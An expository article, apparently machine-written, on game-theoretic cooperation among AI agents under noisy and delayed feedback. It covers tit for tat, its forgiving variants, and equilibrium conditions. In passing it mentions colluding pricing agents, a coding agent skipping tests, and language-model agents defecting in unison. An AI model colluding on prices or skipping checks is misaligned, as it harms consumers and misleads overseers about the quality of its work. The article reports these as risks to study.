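# Cooperation and Defection Among AI Agents Under Delayed and Noisy Feedback

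## The games, the two faults in information, and what it means to settle

In a social dilemma, each participant can cooperate, by taking the action that helps the group, or defect, by taking the one that serves only itself. Each gains by defecting whatever the others do, or is at least tempted to defect, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Economists, biologists and political scientists have studied these situations since the 1950s, mostly with people, firms and animals in mind. AI agents now face them too, when they share a computing budget or set prices against each other, and they often act on information that is late, wrong or both. An agent may keep helping a partner that stopped reciprocating an hour ago, or punish one that never defected.

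This literature uses "agent" for three kinds of program. Some agents follow a fixed rule that a programmer wrote, such as "match the cheapest competitor", which stays the same while the world around it changes. Reinforcement learners change their strategy by trial and error, so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. Language-model agents run a large language model in a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes as plan, act, observe, repeat. The model's trained parameters usually stay fixed during deployment, but what the agent reads and writes becomes part of the text it conditions on at the next step, so its behaviour can drift within a single interaction. An agent of any kind is called reactive if it responds only to the latest signal and keeps no memory of earlier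 rewards or punishments.

### The games

The most studied social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R = 3. If both defect, each earns the punishment P = 1. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector earns the temptation T = 5 and the cooperator earns S = 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

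Two related games each come from swapping a pair of these payoffs. In the snowdrift game, a drift blocks the road for two drivers. Each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, so cooperating against a defector gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the partner will cooperate.

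| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Defect against a cooperator (T) | Cooperate against a defector (S) | Both defect (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The difference shows up when an agent meets partners at random from a large population in which a fraction x cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3x on average and defecting earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, which is always larger. In the snowdrift game, cooperating earns 1 + 2x and defecting earns 5x. The two are equal at x = 1/3, and cooperating earns more below that point while defecting earns more above it. The stag hunt also balances at x = 1/3, but there cooperating earns more only when x is above 1/3.

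Many dilemmas involve a whole group. In the public-goods game, each of n agents decides whether to contribute. A contribution costs the contributor c and produces a benefit b, which the group shares equally, so the contributor gets back only b/n. The game is a dilemma when c is between b/n and b. If c were below b/n, each agent would gain by contributing, and if c were above b, a contribution would cost more than the whole group gained from it. For example, with ten agents, b = 3 and c = 1, each contributor gets back 0.3 from its own contribution and so loses 0.7 by contributing, whatever the other nine do. Yet each agent ends up with 3 − 1 = 2 if all ten contribute, and with nothing if nobody does.

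### One round or many

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection. The stag hunt has one in which both players cooperate, one in which both defect, and a mixed one in which both choose at random. The snowdrift game has two in which one driver shovels and the other sits, and a mixed one in which each shovels with probability 1/3.

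Repetition changes the calculation. If both players know which round is the last, nothing they do there can bring later retaliation, so they defect in it; that makes the round before it effectively the last, and the reasoning runs all the way back to the start. If the game has no known end, a player that defects today may lose the partner's cooperation tomorrow, and cooperation can then be an equilibrium among self-interested players. Tit for tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move, is the best-known way of making that threat. (The repeated game also requires 2R to exceed T + S, here 6 against 5, so that taking turns at exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation.)

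All of this depends on accurate and timely information. A threat to retaliate deters nobody from defecting if the partner making it cannot see the defection, sees it weeks later, or mistakes cooperation for defection.

### Noise and delay

Noise comes in several forms, which do different damage. In an action error, an agent does the opposite of what it intended, and both sides see what it did. Language models have intentions only in a loose sense, but they can make a similar error because they choose their output by weighted random sampling. An agent that assigns 99% probability to cooperating will still defect about once in a hundred rounds, and has only a 37% chance of cooperating in all hundred. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sampling among the sources of instability in such agents, along with nondeterminism in the computation and sensitivity to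 prompt wording, and cites evidence that larger models do not necessarily remove the problem.

A perception error, in which an agent misreads what another did, is worse because the two may remember different histories. One believes it is retaliating, while the other believes it was attacked without provocation. A false report from a third party has the same effect. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes an experiment in which a listener agent chose among routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to 0.62 for Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 0.85 for its Mythos 5 model. The experiment measures general gullibility, since the lies concerned road conditions rather than other agents' moves. Still, an agent that cannot detect false traffic reports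 is unlikely to do well with false reports about its partners.

When payoffs are noisy, the record of past actions is accurate, but the payoffs are an unreliable guide to the effects of those actions. A pricing agent that learns from daily profit may hold its price steady, earn more on Tuesday than on Monday because of the weather, and then credit the gain to the wrong decision. Small samples also add noise. Suppose a supplier's agent honours 80% of its agreements, and a purchasing agent has dealt with it five times. About one time in four, the purchaser will have seen three or fewer agreements honoured, and will judge a fairly reliable partner to be a poor one.

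Delay, usually written τ, is the time between an action and the moment its effect or report influences another decision. The simplest case is late observation, as when a shopping agent reads a price list that the marketplace refreshes once an hour. With a late payoff, the agent sees the action at once but its consequences only later. For example, a coding agent that skips a test saves time today, but the bug surfaces a month later in somebody else's module. With a late institutional response, the authority acts slowly even though the agents may know everything. A marketplace might need weeks of price records before it suspends a group of colluding sales agents, which collect the profits in the meantime.

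Late information differs from noisy information in that it was once true. Random errors tend to cancel when many agents make them independently, but a hundred agents that read the same old price list are all wrong in the same direction at once. Averaging, the usual way to reduce noise, can also make delay worse. An agent that averages its last ten observations gets a steadier estimate, but one that is about five rounds old.

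### Fixed points, cycles and collapses

A thermostat with a slow sensor illustrates most of the possible outcomes. Suppose a heater changes its output once a minute, and each change shifts the room's temperature by 80% of the gap between the sensor's reading and the target. The target temperature is a fixed point, which is a state that does not change once reached. It is stable if small disturbances die out.

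Suppose the room has been one degree too cold for some time when the heater starts. With an up-to-date sensor, the gap shrinks to 0.2 degrees after one minute and 0.04 after two. If the reading is a minute old, the heater keeps heating after the room is warm enough. The room becomes 0.76 degrees too warm, then 0.55 too cold, then 0.38 too warm, and gradually settles. If the reading is two minutes old, the room becomes 1.56 degrees too warm, then 2.15 too cold, and the swings keep growing. The heater follows the same rule in all three cases and the sensor never gives a false reading, so the different outcomes come only from the age of the reading.

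A real heater has a maximum output, so the swings stop growing at some size and then repeat. This is a limit cycle, an oscillation to which the system returns after a small disturbance. If the sensor's lag increased gradually, disturbances would at some point stop dying out and a lasting oscillation would appear. Mathematicians call that point a Hopf bifurcation, and the lag at which the fixed point becomes unstable is the critical delay. A later section derives its formula for populations of agents. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, with a mathematical model in which agents pass claims to each other and a checker corrects them late.

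When the delay is just below the critical value, the room's temperature swings a good deal and takes a long time to settle. If draughts keep disturbing it, the swings never quite stop. This is a noise-sustained cycle, and it can be hard to tell from a limit cycle by the thermometer alone. Blocking the draughts would stop it, but would not stop a limit cycle.

A metastable state lasts a long time but eventually ends through a rare large fluctuation. For example, the heater might have a safety switch that shuts it off when the temperature suddenly changes by five degrees, and keeps it off until someone resets it. Ordinary draughts never trip the switch, so the room may hold its temperature for years and would seem stable to anyone who watched only the first year. Then one unusually strong gust trips the switch, and the room stays cold.

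A system can be chaotic without any randomness. It follows exact rules but never repeats itself, and two copies that start a thousandth of a degree apart soon behave in unrelated ways. Even someone who knows the rules can predict it only a short time ahead.

We measure cooperation by x, the fraction of agents that cooperate. Suppose agents gradually switch to whichever action currently earns more. In the snowdrift game, x = 1/3 is then a stable fixed point, because defecting earns more when x is above 1/3 and cooperating earns more when x is below it. In the stag hunt, x = 1/3 is an unstable fixed point, so a population slightly above it moves to full cooperation and one slightly below it moves to none.

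### Why an equilibrium may never arrive

The snowdrift population settles at one third cooperators because its agents adjust gradually. Suppose instead that every agent plays whatever would have earned the highest payoff against the previous round's population. If a fifth cooperated last round, cooperating has the higher payoff, so everybody cooperates. Defecting then has the higher payoff, so everybody defects in the next round, and the population keeps alternating between full cooperation and full defection. The equilibrium at one third still exists, but these agents never reach it. They earn an average of 1.5 per round, compared with about 1.67 at the equilibrium.

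Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make this point about AI systems in general in their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They argue that a list of equilibria is a poor guide to agents that keep adapting to each other, and that it is better to treat the whole group as a dynamical system whose changing state includes the agents' strategies. Their leading example is Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action. For a single learner, a theorem guarantees convergence to the best policy under modest conditions. When several such learners have partly conflicting interests, the same method can cycle without end. They also cite an analysis of automated bidders in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and honest bidding is in theory the best strategy whatever the others do. The bidders' adjustments can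 fail to converge, and the auction then no longer produces the honest bidding it was designed to encourage.

The survey's best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly a trillion dollars in 15 minutes amid a surge of automated trading. Later studies concluded that the trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues conclude from the episode that a feedback loop that closes in seconds leaves human overseers no time to step in. They acknowledged that most of the work they reviewed concerned small, abstract games with simple learners. They also knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems, although in idealised models of learning chaos can become the norm as the number of agents grows. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the survey, also acknowledged that most of the dynamics the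 survey describes had not yet emerged.

There is more evidence now, though much of it comes from laboratories. In Anthropic's experiments, agents that share a model and a similar context tend to make the same choice at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on one strategy and then all defected at once, which lowered everyone's rewards. Agents that had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate, sent it requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Both results closely resemble the jumping snowdrift population. However, Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be the same model.

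However, variety among agents can also be destabilizing. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) describes traffic driven by language models in which small differences between the agents' decisions grow into large-scale instability, because each car's braking amplifies the disturbance from the car ahead. That mechanism is specific to vehicles in a line, but it suggests that mixing models, the obvious remedy for agents that all act alike, could itself cause instability wherever the environment amplifies differences faster than it damps them.

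Reid and colleagues sketch how a cycle might start in an ordinary market. One energy retailer trims its price, and thousands of consumer agents switch to it together. The retailer responds to the surge by raising its price, the agents all leave for the next-cheapest seller, and that seller raises its price too. This is a hypothetical scenario that nobody has measured. Existing tests would probably not catch it in advance, because developers' published evaluations still examine agents almost entirely one at a time, as Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

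## How one mistake spreads between two reciprocating agents

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, in which submitted programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63 (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007, *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*). Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both, although the entrants to the second knew the result of the first and had tried to improve on it. Knight, Campbell and colleagues recently reproduced the second tournament (2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). But the tournaments had no noise, so they did not reveal a weakness that tit for tat shows only in noisy games.

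### One error between two copies of tit for tat

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat and have cooperated from the start, until A defects by mistake in round 10. In round 11, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. In round 12, A defects and B cooperates, and they keep alternating as long as neither makes another error. Each earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, or 2.5 on average instead of 3. Better information would not help them, because the mistake was an action error that both players saw correctly, and both have followed their rule ever since.

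Only another error can end the alternation, and it may make things worse. Suppose that in round 21 A is due to cooperate and B is due to defect. If B errs, both cooperate, and they go back to earning 3 each per round. If A errs, both defect, and they keep copying each other's defection and earning 1 each. The two outcomes are equally likely. Mutual defection also lasts until the next error, which turns it back into alternation.

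### Why the long-run payoff is 2.25

In any round the pair is in one of four states: CC, CD, DC or DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection and A's move is written first. Suppose each player errs with probability ε in every round, independently of the other. The probability of each next state then depends only on the present state, so the sequence of states is a Markov chain. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the transition probabilities for any two rules that look back one round. For two tit-for-tat players, the probabilities are as follows.

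| From | To CC | To CD | To DC | To DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Each row sums to 1, as in any transition matrix, and here each column does too. So if the pair is equally likely to be in each of the four states in one round, it is equally likely to be in each in the next. Errors can take the pair from any state to any other, so this even split is the only distribution the chain can settle into. The long-run mean payoff is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 regardless of ε, the same as if both players chose their moves by independent coin tosses.

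The error rate does affect how long the decline takes. A's move in round t copies B's move in round t − 1, which copied A's in round t − 2, and so on back to the initial cooperation. Each error along the way reverses the move, so A cooperates in round t if the number of errors is even. After many rounds, that number is about as likely to be odd as even. With error rate ε, the probability that a player cooperates in round t is 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2ε)^t. At a 1% error rate, the expected payoff is 2.58 in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100. At 0.1%, it takes about ten times as long to fall as far. Two agents that meet for twenty rounds may therefore never notice the problem, but if they trade every minute, their expected payoff will fall to about 2.3 within a day even at the lower rate.

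Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low noise drastically reduces the performance of tit for tat. The theorem concerns fixed rules and holds for any pair of programs that follow them. Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity, which a player can do without inviting exploitation.

### Ways to stop the retaliation

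Only one player needs to show restraint to stop a mistake from spreading. Imhof and colleagues derive an approximation for small error rates ε in which a player that always cooperates earns 3 − 4ε against tit for tat, far more than the 2.25 that tit for tat earns against itself. But a player that always cooperates earns nothing against a defector, so the repairs are all designed to forgive mistakes without forgiving every defection.

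**Generous tit for tat** always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. If A defects by mistake, B forgives with probability q. If B retaliates, A forgives with the same probability, and so on. The pair retaliates (1 − q)/q times on average, so it recovers faster when q is higher. But if q is too high, a partner can score more by defecting than by cooperating.

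Two calculations set the limit on q for patient players who seldom err. A partner that always defects earns T when the generous player forgives and P when it does not, or qT + (1 − q)P on average. This is less than R only if q is below (R − P)/(T − P), which is 2/4 = 1/2 here. A subtler partner defects once and then cooperates. It gains T − R at once, and in the next round it gets S instead of R with probability 1 − q. The defection loses it money only if (1 − q)(R − S) exceeds T − R, so q must be below 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Longer runs of defection combine these two cases. The limit is therefore

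q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 1/3.

At exactly 1/3, an occasional defection breaks even. At that value, the pair retaliates twice on average before recovering from an error. Each defection against a cooperator lowers the pair's combined payoff from 6 points to 5, so the error and the retaliations that follow lower it by about three points in total.

**Contrite tit for tat**, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, keeps track of whether each player is in good or bad standing. Cooperating puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts it in bad standing unless it was in good standing and its partner was not. A player cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing. After A defects by mistake, it is in bad standing, so it cooperates in the next round while B retaliates. B's defection was justified, so B keeps its good standing, and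 A regains its own by cooperating. Both cooperate from then on, and the pair loses only two points to the error.

**Win-stay lose-shift**, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. If A defects by mistake while both agents are cooperating, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and return to cooperation two rounds after the error. Over the two disrupted rounds, the pair earns five fewer points in total than if both had kept cooperating.

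A fourth option, tit for two tats, defects only after its partner defects twice in a row. A single error causes no retaliation, but a partner that alternates between defection and cooperation is never punished and earns an average of 4 per round.

| Rule | Play from the error onward | Mean payoff at 1% errors | Average payoff of its best exploiter among the simple ones above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | DC, CD, DC, CD, … | 2.25 | 2.5, by alternating |
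| Generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | DC, then two retaliations on average | 2.97 | 3, by alternating |
| Contrite tit for tat | DC, CD, CC | 2.98 | 2.5, by alternating |
| Win-stay lose-shift | DC, DD, CC | 2.95 | 3, by always defecting |
| Tit for two tats | DC, CC | 2.99 | 4, by alternating |

The means come from the losses above, for two players that follow the same rule and each make a mistake in 1% of rounds. The last column excludes errors.

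Against a constant defector, win-stay lose-shift alternates between defecting, which earns it 1, and cooperating, which earns it 0. The defector earns P and T in turn, an average of (1 + 5)/2 = 3 per round, which is exactly what two win-stay lose-shift players earn from each other. Defection is unprofitable only if 2R is greater than T + P, and with the standard payoffs both are 6. If the game has any chance of ending after each round, defection becomes profitable. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the rule is stable only if T + wP is less than R + wR, where w is the probability of another round. With the standard payoffs, w would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Slightly raising R or lowering T would make the rule stable when w is close enough to 1.

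### When the players remember different histories

Perception errors hurt tit for tat as much as action errors do. A player that misreads cooperation as defection retaliates, and its partner sees an unprovoked defection. The players then alternate between cooperating and defecting, and their long-run mean payoff is again 2.25.

Contrite tit for tat also fails when a player misreads a move. Suppose A misreads B's cooperation as a defection. A now considers B to be in bad standing, so it defects and counts its own defection as justified. B sees a defection without cause and retaliates, also counting its move as justified. A then records a second undeserved defection by B. Contrition works only if the player that caused the trouble can tell that it did, but here each player always counts itself as the injured party, so neither makes amends. Boerlijst and colleagues find that the two earn (T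 + S)/2 = 2.5 on average after the mistake.

Generous tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift recover because neither strategy needs to know which player was at fault. A generous player forgives a third of the defections it sees, regardless of who started the conflict. Under win-stay lose-shift, A's misreading makes it switch to defection. Then, as before, B loses and switches, both defect, and both return to cooperation.

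That recovery takes time, though, and another error may occur before it is complete. Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, argue that neither rule has been shown to sustain cooperation when misperceptions are common. They propose a version of contrite tit for tat in which a player that sees an unjustified defection calls in a third-party arbitrator. If the arbitrator confirms the defection, the accused loses its good standing; otherwise, the accuser does. Even a wrong verdict settles the dispute, because both players then agree on who should accept the next retaliation.

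The arbitrator's verdicts still have to be right fairly often, or players could defect and hope to be cleared. In Boyd and Mathew's mathematical model, when cooperating benefits the partner three times as much as it costs the cooperator, the arbitrator must be right about 75% of the time if errors are rare and about 80% if they are common. Boyd and Mathew were writing about human societies, but a transaction log that two software agents both accept could serve the same purpose, and would probably be more accurate than a village meeting.

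### Which repair wins

The best way to recover from a mistake depends on the opponents. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift as responses to noise in the form of action errors. It used tournaments, mathematical analysis and ecological simulations, in which successful rules become more common. Generous tit for tat did very well against rules that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat did even better against rules that had, because it restored cooperation quickly.

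Boerlijst and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They simulated populations of rules that could take both players' standing into account, with random mutants and an error rate of 0.1%. Every run started with constant defection. With T = 5.5, 79 of 100 runs ended in contrite tit for tat or close relatives of it. With T = 3.5, 71 did, and another 20 ended in win-stay lose-shift or something close to it. But every player in these simulations knew everyone's standing correctly. They conclude that contrite tit for tat cannot persist once perception errors are included, and they describe Prudent Pavlov, a variant of win-stay lose-shift that withstands both kinds of error.

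Different rules win when agents don't track standing. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated rules that respond only to the partner's last move, with some randomness. Tit for tat helped cooperation get started among defectors, but more generous rules then displaced it, as Grim (1996) recounts in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) also let rules respond to their own last move, and win-stay lose-shift was unexpectedly successful.

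Imhof and colleagues later proved a version of this result for a population that contains only constant cooperators, constant defectors, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift. Each player can pay a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. When the population is large and mutants are rare, win-stay lose-shift takes over if the benefit is more than twice the cost, and constant defection takes over if it is less. This is the same borderline as before, because 2R equals T + P in this game when the benefit is twice the cost. Tit for tat never takes over, but without it, win-stay lose-shift would need a benefit of at least three times the cost to do so. The outcome also depends on which rules compete. With a benefit of 1.5 times the cost, constant defection had a 97% share in their numerical results for 10,000 players. When they added a generous tit for tat that forgives one defection in ten, constant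 defection's share fell to 36% and generous tit for tat had 63%.

So no repair is best in every setting. The case for contrition is strongest when the agents share a reliable record. If they may misread each other, generosity seems safer, because it doesn't require them to agree on what happened and doesn't break down against an agent that always defects.

### What people do

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle this problem by having 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas on computers. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, and in the main condition each move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. Participants learned when their own move had been reversed but saw their partner's move only after any reversal, so they could not tell a mistake from a deliberate defection. A player who cooperated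 gave up two points, and the partner gained between three and eight.

People cooperated in 32% of rounds when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, the least favourable setting, and in 49% to 61% of rounds in the other settings. The researchers also varied the noise at the highest benefit.

| Chance that a move is reversed | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after retaliating | Estimated share playing tit for tat |
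|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% | 14% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% | 4% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 7% |

Noise made people more patient with a first defection, and many explained afterwards that they had assumed it was an error. But their patience fell when the error rate rose from 1/16 to 1/8, which surprised the researchers. To estimate which rules people followed, the researchers fitted 20 candidate strategies to the moves. At an error rate of 1/16, 66% of players used tit for two tats or tit for three tats, which retaliate only after two or three defections in a row. Nobody appeared to play win-stay lose-shift, even where it was an equilibrium. The researchers had suspected that people would find it odd to start cooperating just after both sides had defected, as this strategy requires.

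Patient strategies also scored well. At the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, tit for two tats would have earned 29.7 points per game against the actual mix of players, compared with 25.4 for win-stay lose-shift and 21.0 for constant defection, yet an estimated 23% of players always defected. Tit for tat would have earned 29.0, only slightly less than the best of the rules people used, because it does badly mainly against itself and most of its partners here would have forgiven an error. A version of tit for two tats that opened with a defection would have earned slightly more than any of these, but no one seems to have used it.

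The games lasted only about eight rounds on average, so they provide little evidence about long feuds, and the estimated shares depend on which candidate strategies were included. The main finding seems solid. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, a successful one from 2016. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, reports consistent results from another experiment with people. Noise reduced cooperation when the partner followed strict tit for tat, and generosity helped to overcome the damage. These experiments don't show how language models play these strategies, since a model trained on human text may not respond as patiently as people do.

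### Late replies

When reports are delayed, each player copies the move its partner made L rounds earlier. Ordinary tit for tat has L = 1. With L = 5, a mistake in round 10 leads to retaliation in round 15 and counter-retaliation in round 20, while the players keep cooperating in the rounds between. Each round affects only the rounds that follow it at intervals of five, so the game is equivalent to five interleaved games of ordinary tit for tat.

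Each of these games follows the Markov chain above, so the long-run mean is 2.25 for each game and for the whole. The delay only slows the decline. Each game gets one round in five, so it takes five times as long to reach the same point. With a 1% error rate, the expected payoff in round 100 is about 2.81, compared with 2.38 without the delay. Because payoffs stay higher for longer when a pair replies late, a short test could easily miss the problem.

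The repairs still work if the players apply them separately to each of the L games. Generous tit for tat still takes two retaliations on average to recover, now L rounds apart, and win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation after 2L rounds instead of two. The total payoff lost to an error stays the same, so the long-run averages do not change.

But an agent may apply a late payoff to its latest move instead of the move that earned it. Suppose two win-stay lose-shift players do this, with payoffs arriving one round late. If A defects by mistake, the moves from that round on, with A's listed first, are DC, DC, DD, DC, CD, CC, and then DC again. Both players cooperate in the sixth round, but A then receives its payoff of 0 from the fifth round and switches to defection. With no further errors, this six-round cycle repeats forever, and A averages about 3.17 per round while B averages 1.5.

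Delaying the payoff removes the property that made the rule forgiving. Normally, mutual defection and mutual cooperation both lead to mutual cooperation, so disturbances can die out. When the payoff arrives one round late and the agents credit it to the wrong action, each two-round history can arise from only one earlier history, and steady cooperation can arise only from steady cooperation. The columns of the transition table then sum to 1 again, so with occasional errors the long-run mean payoff falls to 2.25, the same as for tit for tat.

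Delay also affects deliberate defection. A player that defects against a partner with L = 5 receives the temptation payoff for five rounds before the partner first retaliates. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the player values later rounds.

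## When cooperation can be an equilibrium if defection is seen late or unclearly

Tit for tat and its variants are fixed rules, and a player that follows one might do better by dropping it. Whether self-interested players keep cooperating depends on how much they value later rounds, which economists express with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point two rounds ahead is worth δ², and so on. The discount factor can also stand for the probability of another round after each one, and the game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Unless stated otherwise, the average payoffs below discount later rounds in this way.

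### Defections that come to light late

The harshest threat a player can make is grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting forever. Suppose again that players respond to a defection L rounds after it happened. A defector then earns T for L rounds and P in every later round, or (1 − δ^L)T + δ^L P on average. A cooperator earns R. Defection doesn't pay if

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2.

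The minimum discount factor is 0.50 for L = 1, 0.87 for L = 5 and 0.93 for L = 10. If δ is the chance of another round, δ^L is the chance that the game is still going when the punishment starts. With the standard payoffs, that chance must be at least one half for cooperation to be an equilibrium. The effect of a delay therefore depends on how long the relationship is likely to last. Seeing prices an hour late hardly weakens deterrence between two sellers that will compete for years, but a report that arrives after an hour does not deter defection between two agents that share a task for ten minutes.

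This calculation is a special case of a broader theorem when players are patient. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. With more players, the theorem needs a further condition on the payoffs. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the result to players that see each other's actions accurately but after fixed delays, which may differ from pair to pair.

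### What people do when they can react faster

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how reaction time affects cooperation. Students in California played prisoner's dilemmas lasting 60 seconds. In one version, players could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment, and typically answered a defection within 0.62 seconds. In another, the minute was divided into eight subperiods, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each subperiod. In a third, they saw it only at the end of the minute. Players earned 10 points for mutual cooperation and nothing for cooperating against a defector. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation once behaviour had settled.

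| Temptation T | Punishment P | Reaction lag about 0.6 s | Reaction lag 7.5 s | No chance to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Everyone knew when the game would end, so the usual backward reasoning predicts defection throughout, in every cell of the table. Friedman and Oprea explain the cooperation by assuming that players tolerate small losses. Let τ be the reaction lag as a fraction of the game. A player that plans to cooperate until the end, and switches only in response to a defection, loses at most (T + P − R)τ compared with the best possible timing. One that defects much too early gives up R − P for most of the remaining time. When τ is small, waiting is therefore nearly the best choice whatever the partner plans. With some further assumptions about how players choose when to stop,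 the predicted median share of cooperation is

1 − √2 · Tτ/(R − P).

With T = 18 and P = 4, this falls to zero at a lag of about 14 seconds. Friedman and Oprea then ran new sessions with those payoffs and between 2 and 60 subperiods. Cooperation never took hold at lags of 15 or 30 seconds. It rose almost linearly as the lag shrank, and at one second it came close to the level seen in continuous time. These results support the formula well, although Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that the game has other equilibria with different predictions.

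When a player defected with more than ten seconds left, the pair eventually resumed cooperation in 85% of cases. But players could not misread a move, so this experiment is evidence only about delay.

### Punishing on unclear evidence

Now suppose feedback is prompt but unreliable. After each round, both players see the same signal, either good or bad. A bad signal appears with probability p if both cooperated and with a higher probability q if one defected. Under grim trigger, both players defect forever after the first bad signal.

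Let v be the average payoff that a player expects while the pair is still cooperating. It satisfies

v = (1 − δ)R + δ[(1 − p)v + pP].

A single defection gains T − R in the current round and raises the chance of losing v − P by q − p. It is unprofitable if

(1 − δ)(T − R) ≤ δ(q − p)(v − P).

Solving the first equation for v and substituting the standard payoffs gives

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2p).

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the minimum discount factor is 0.71, compared with 0.50 when signals are accurate. With these payoffs, this threat can work only if a defection more than doubles the chance of a bad signal (q > 2p). Otherwise the minimum is 1 or higher, so no amount of patience is enough.

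With noise, the threat also lowers both players' payoffs. At δ = 0.9, the average payoff is about 2.38 instead of 3, even though neither player ever cheats, because a false alarm ends cooperation after 20 rounds on average. More patient players average even less, only 1.34 at δ = 0.99, because they give more weight to the endless defection that follows.

At δ = 0.9, the players can deter cheating by both defecting for four rounds after each bad signal instead of permanently. Three rounds are just too few. The shorter punishment raises the average payoff to 2.73. The players would cooperate for about twenty rounds, defect for four, and then cooperate again, repeating this pattern for as long as the game lasted.

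### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, based a theory of cartels on this kind of temporary punishment. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce and cannot see what the others produce. All firms see the market price, which depends on total output and random shifts in demand. A low price may therefore mean that a firm overproduced, or only that demand was weak.

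The firms restrict their output until the price falls below an agreed trigger. They then start a price war, producing their one-shot Nash equilibrium output for a fixed number of periods, which lowers the price, before restricting output again. In equilibrium, the added risk of starting a price war exactly offsets the extra profit from producing slightly more. Every firm therefore keeps to its quota, but price wars still occur when demand is weak enough.

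The firms in the model know that nobody cheated, but they still punish each other after a low price. If they didn't, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all start doing it. A firm can't gain by staying out of the price war alone, because the others are already producing their one-shot equilibrium amounts.

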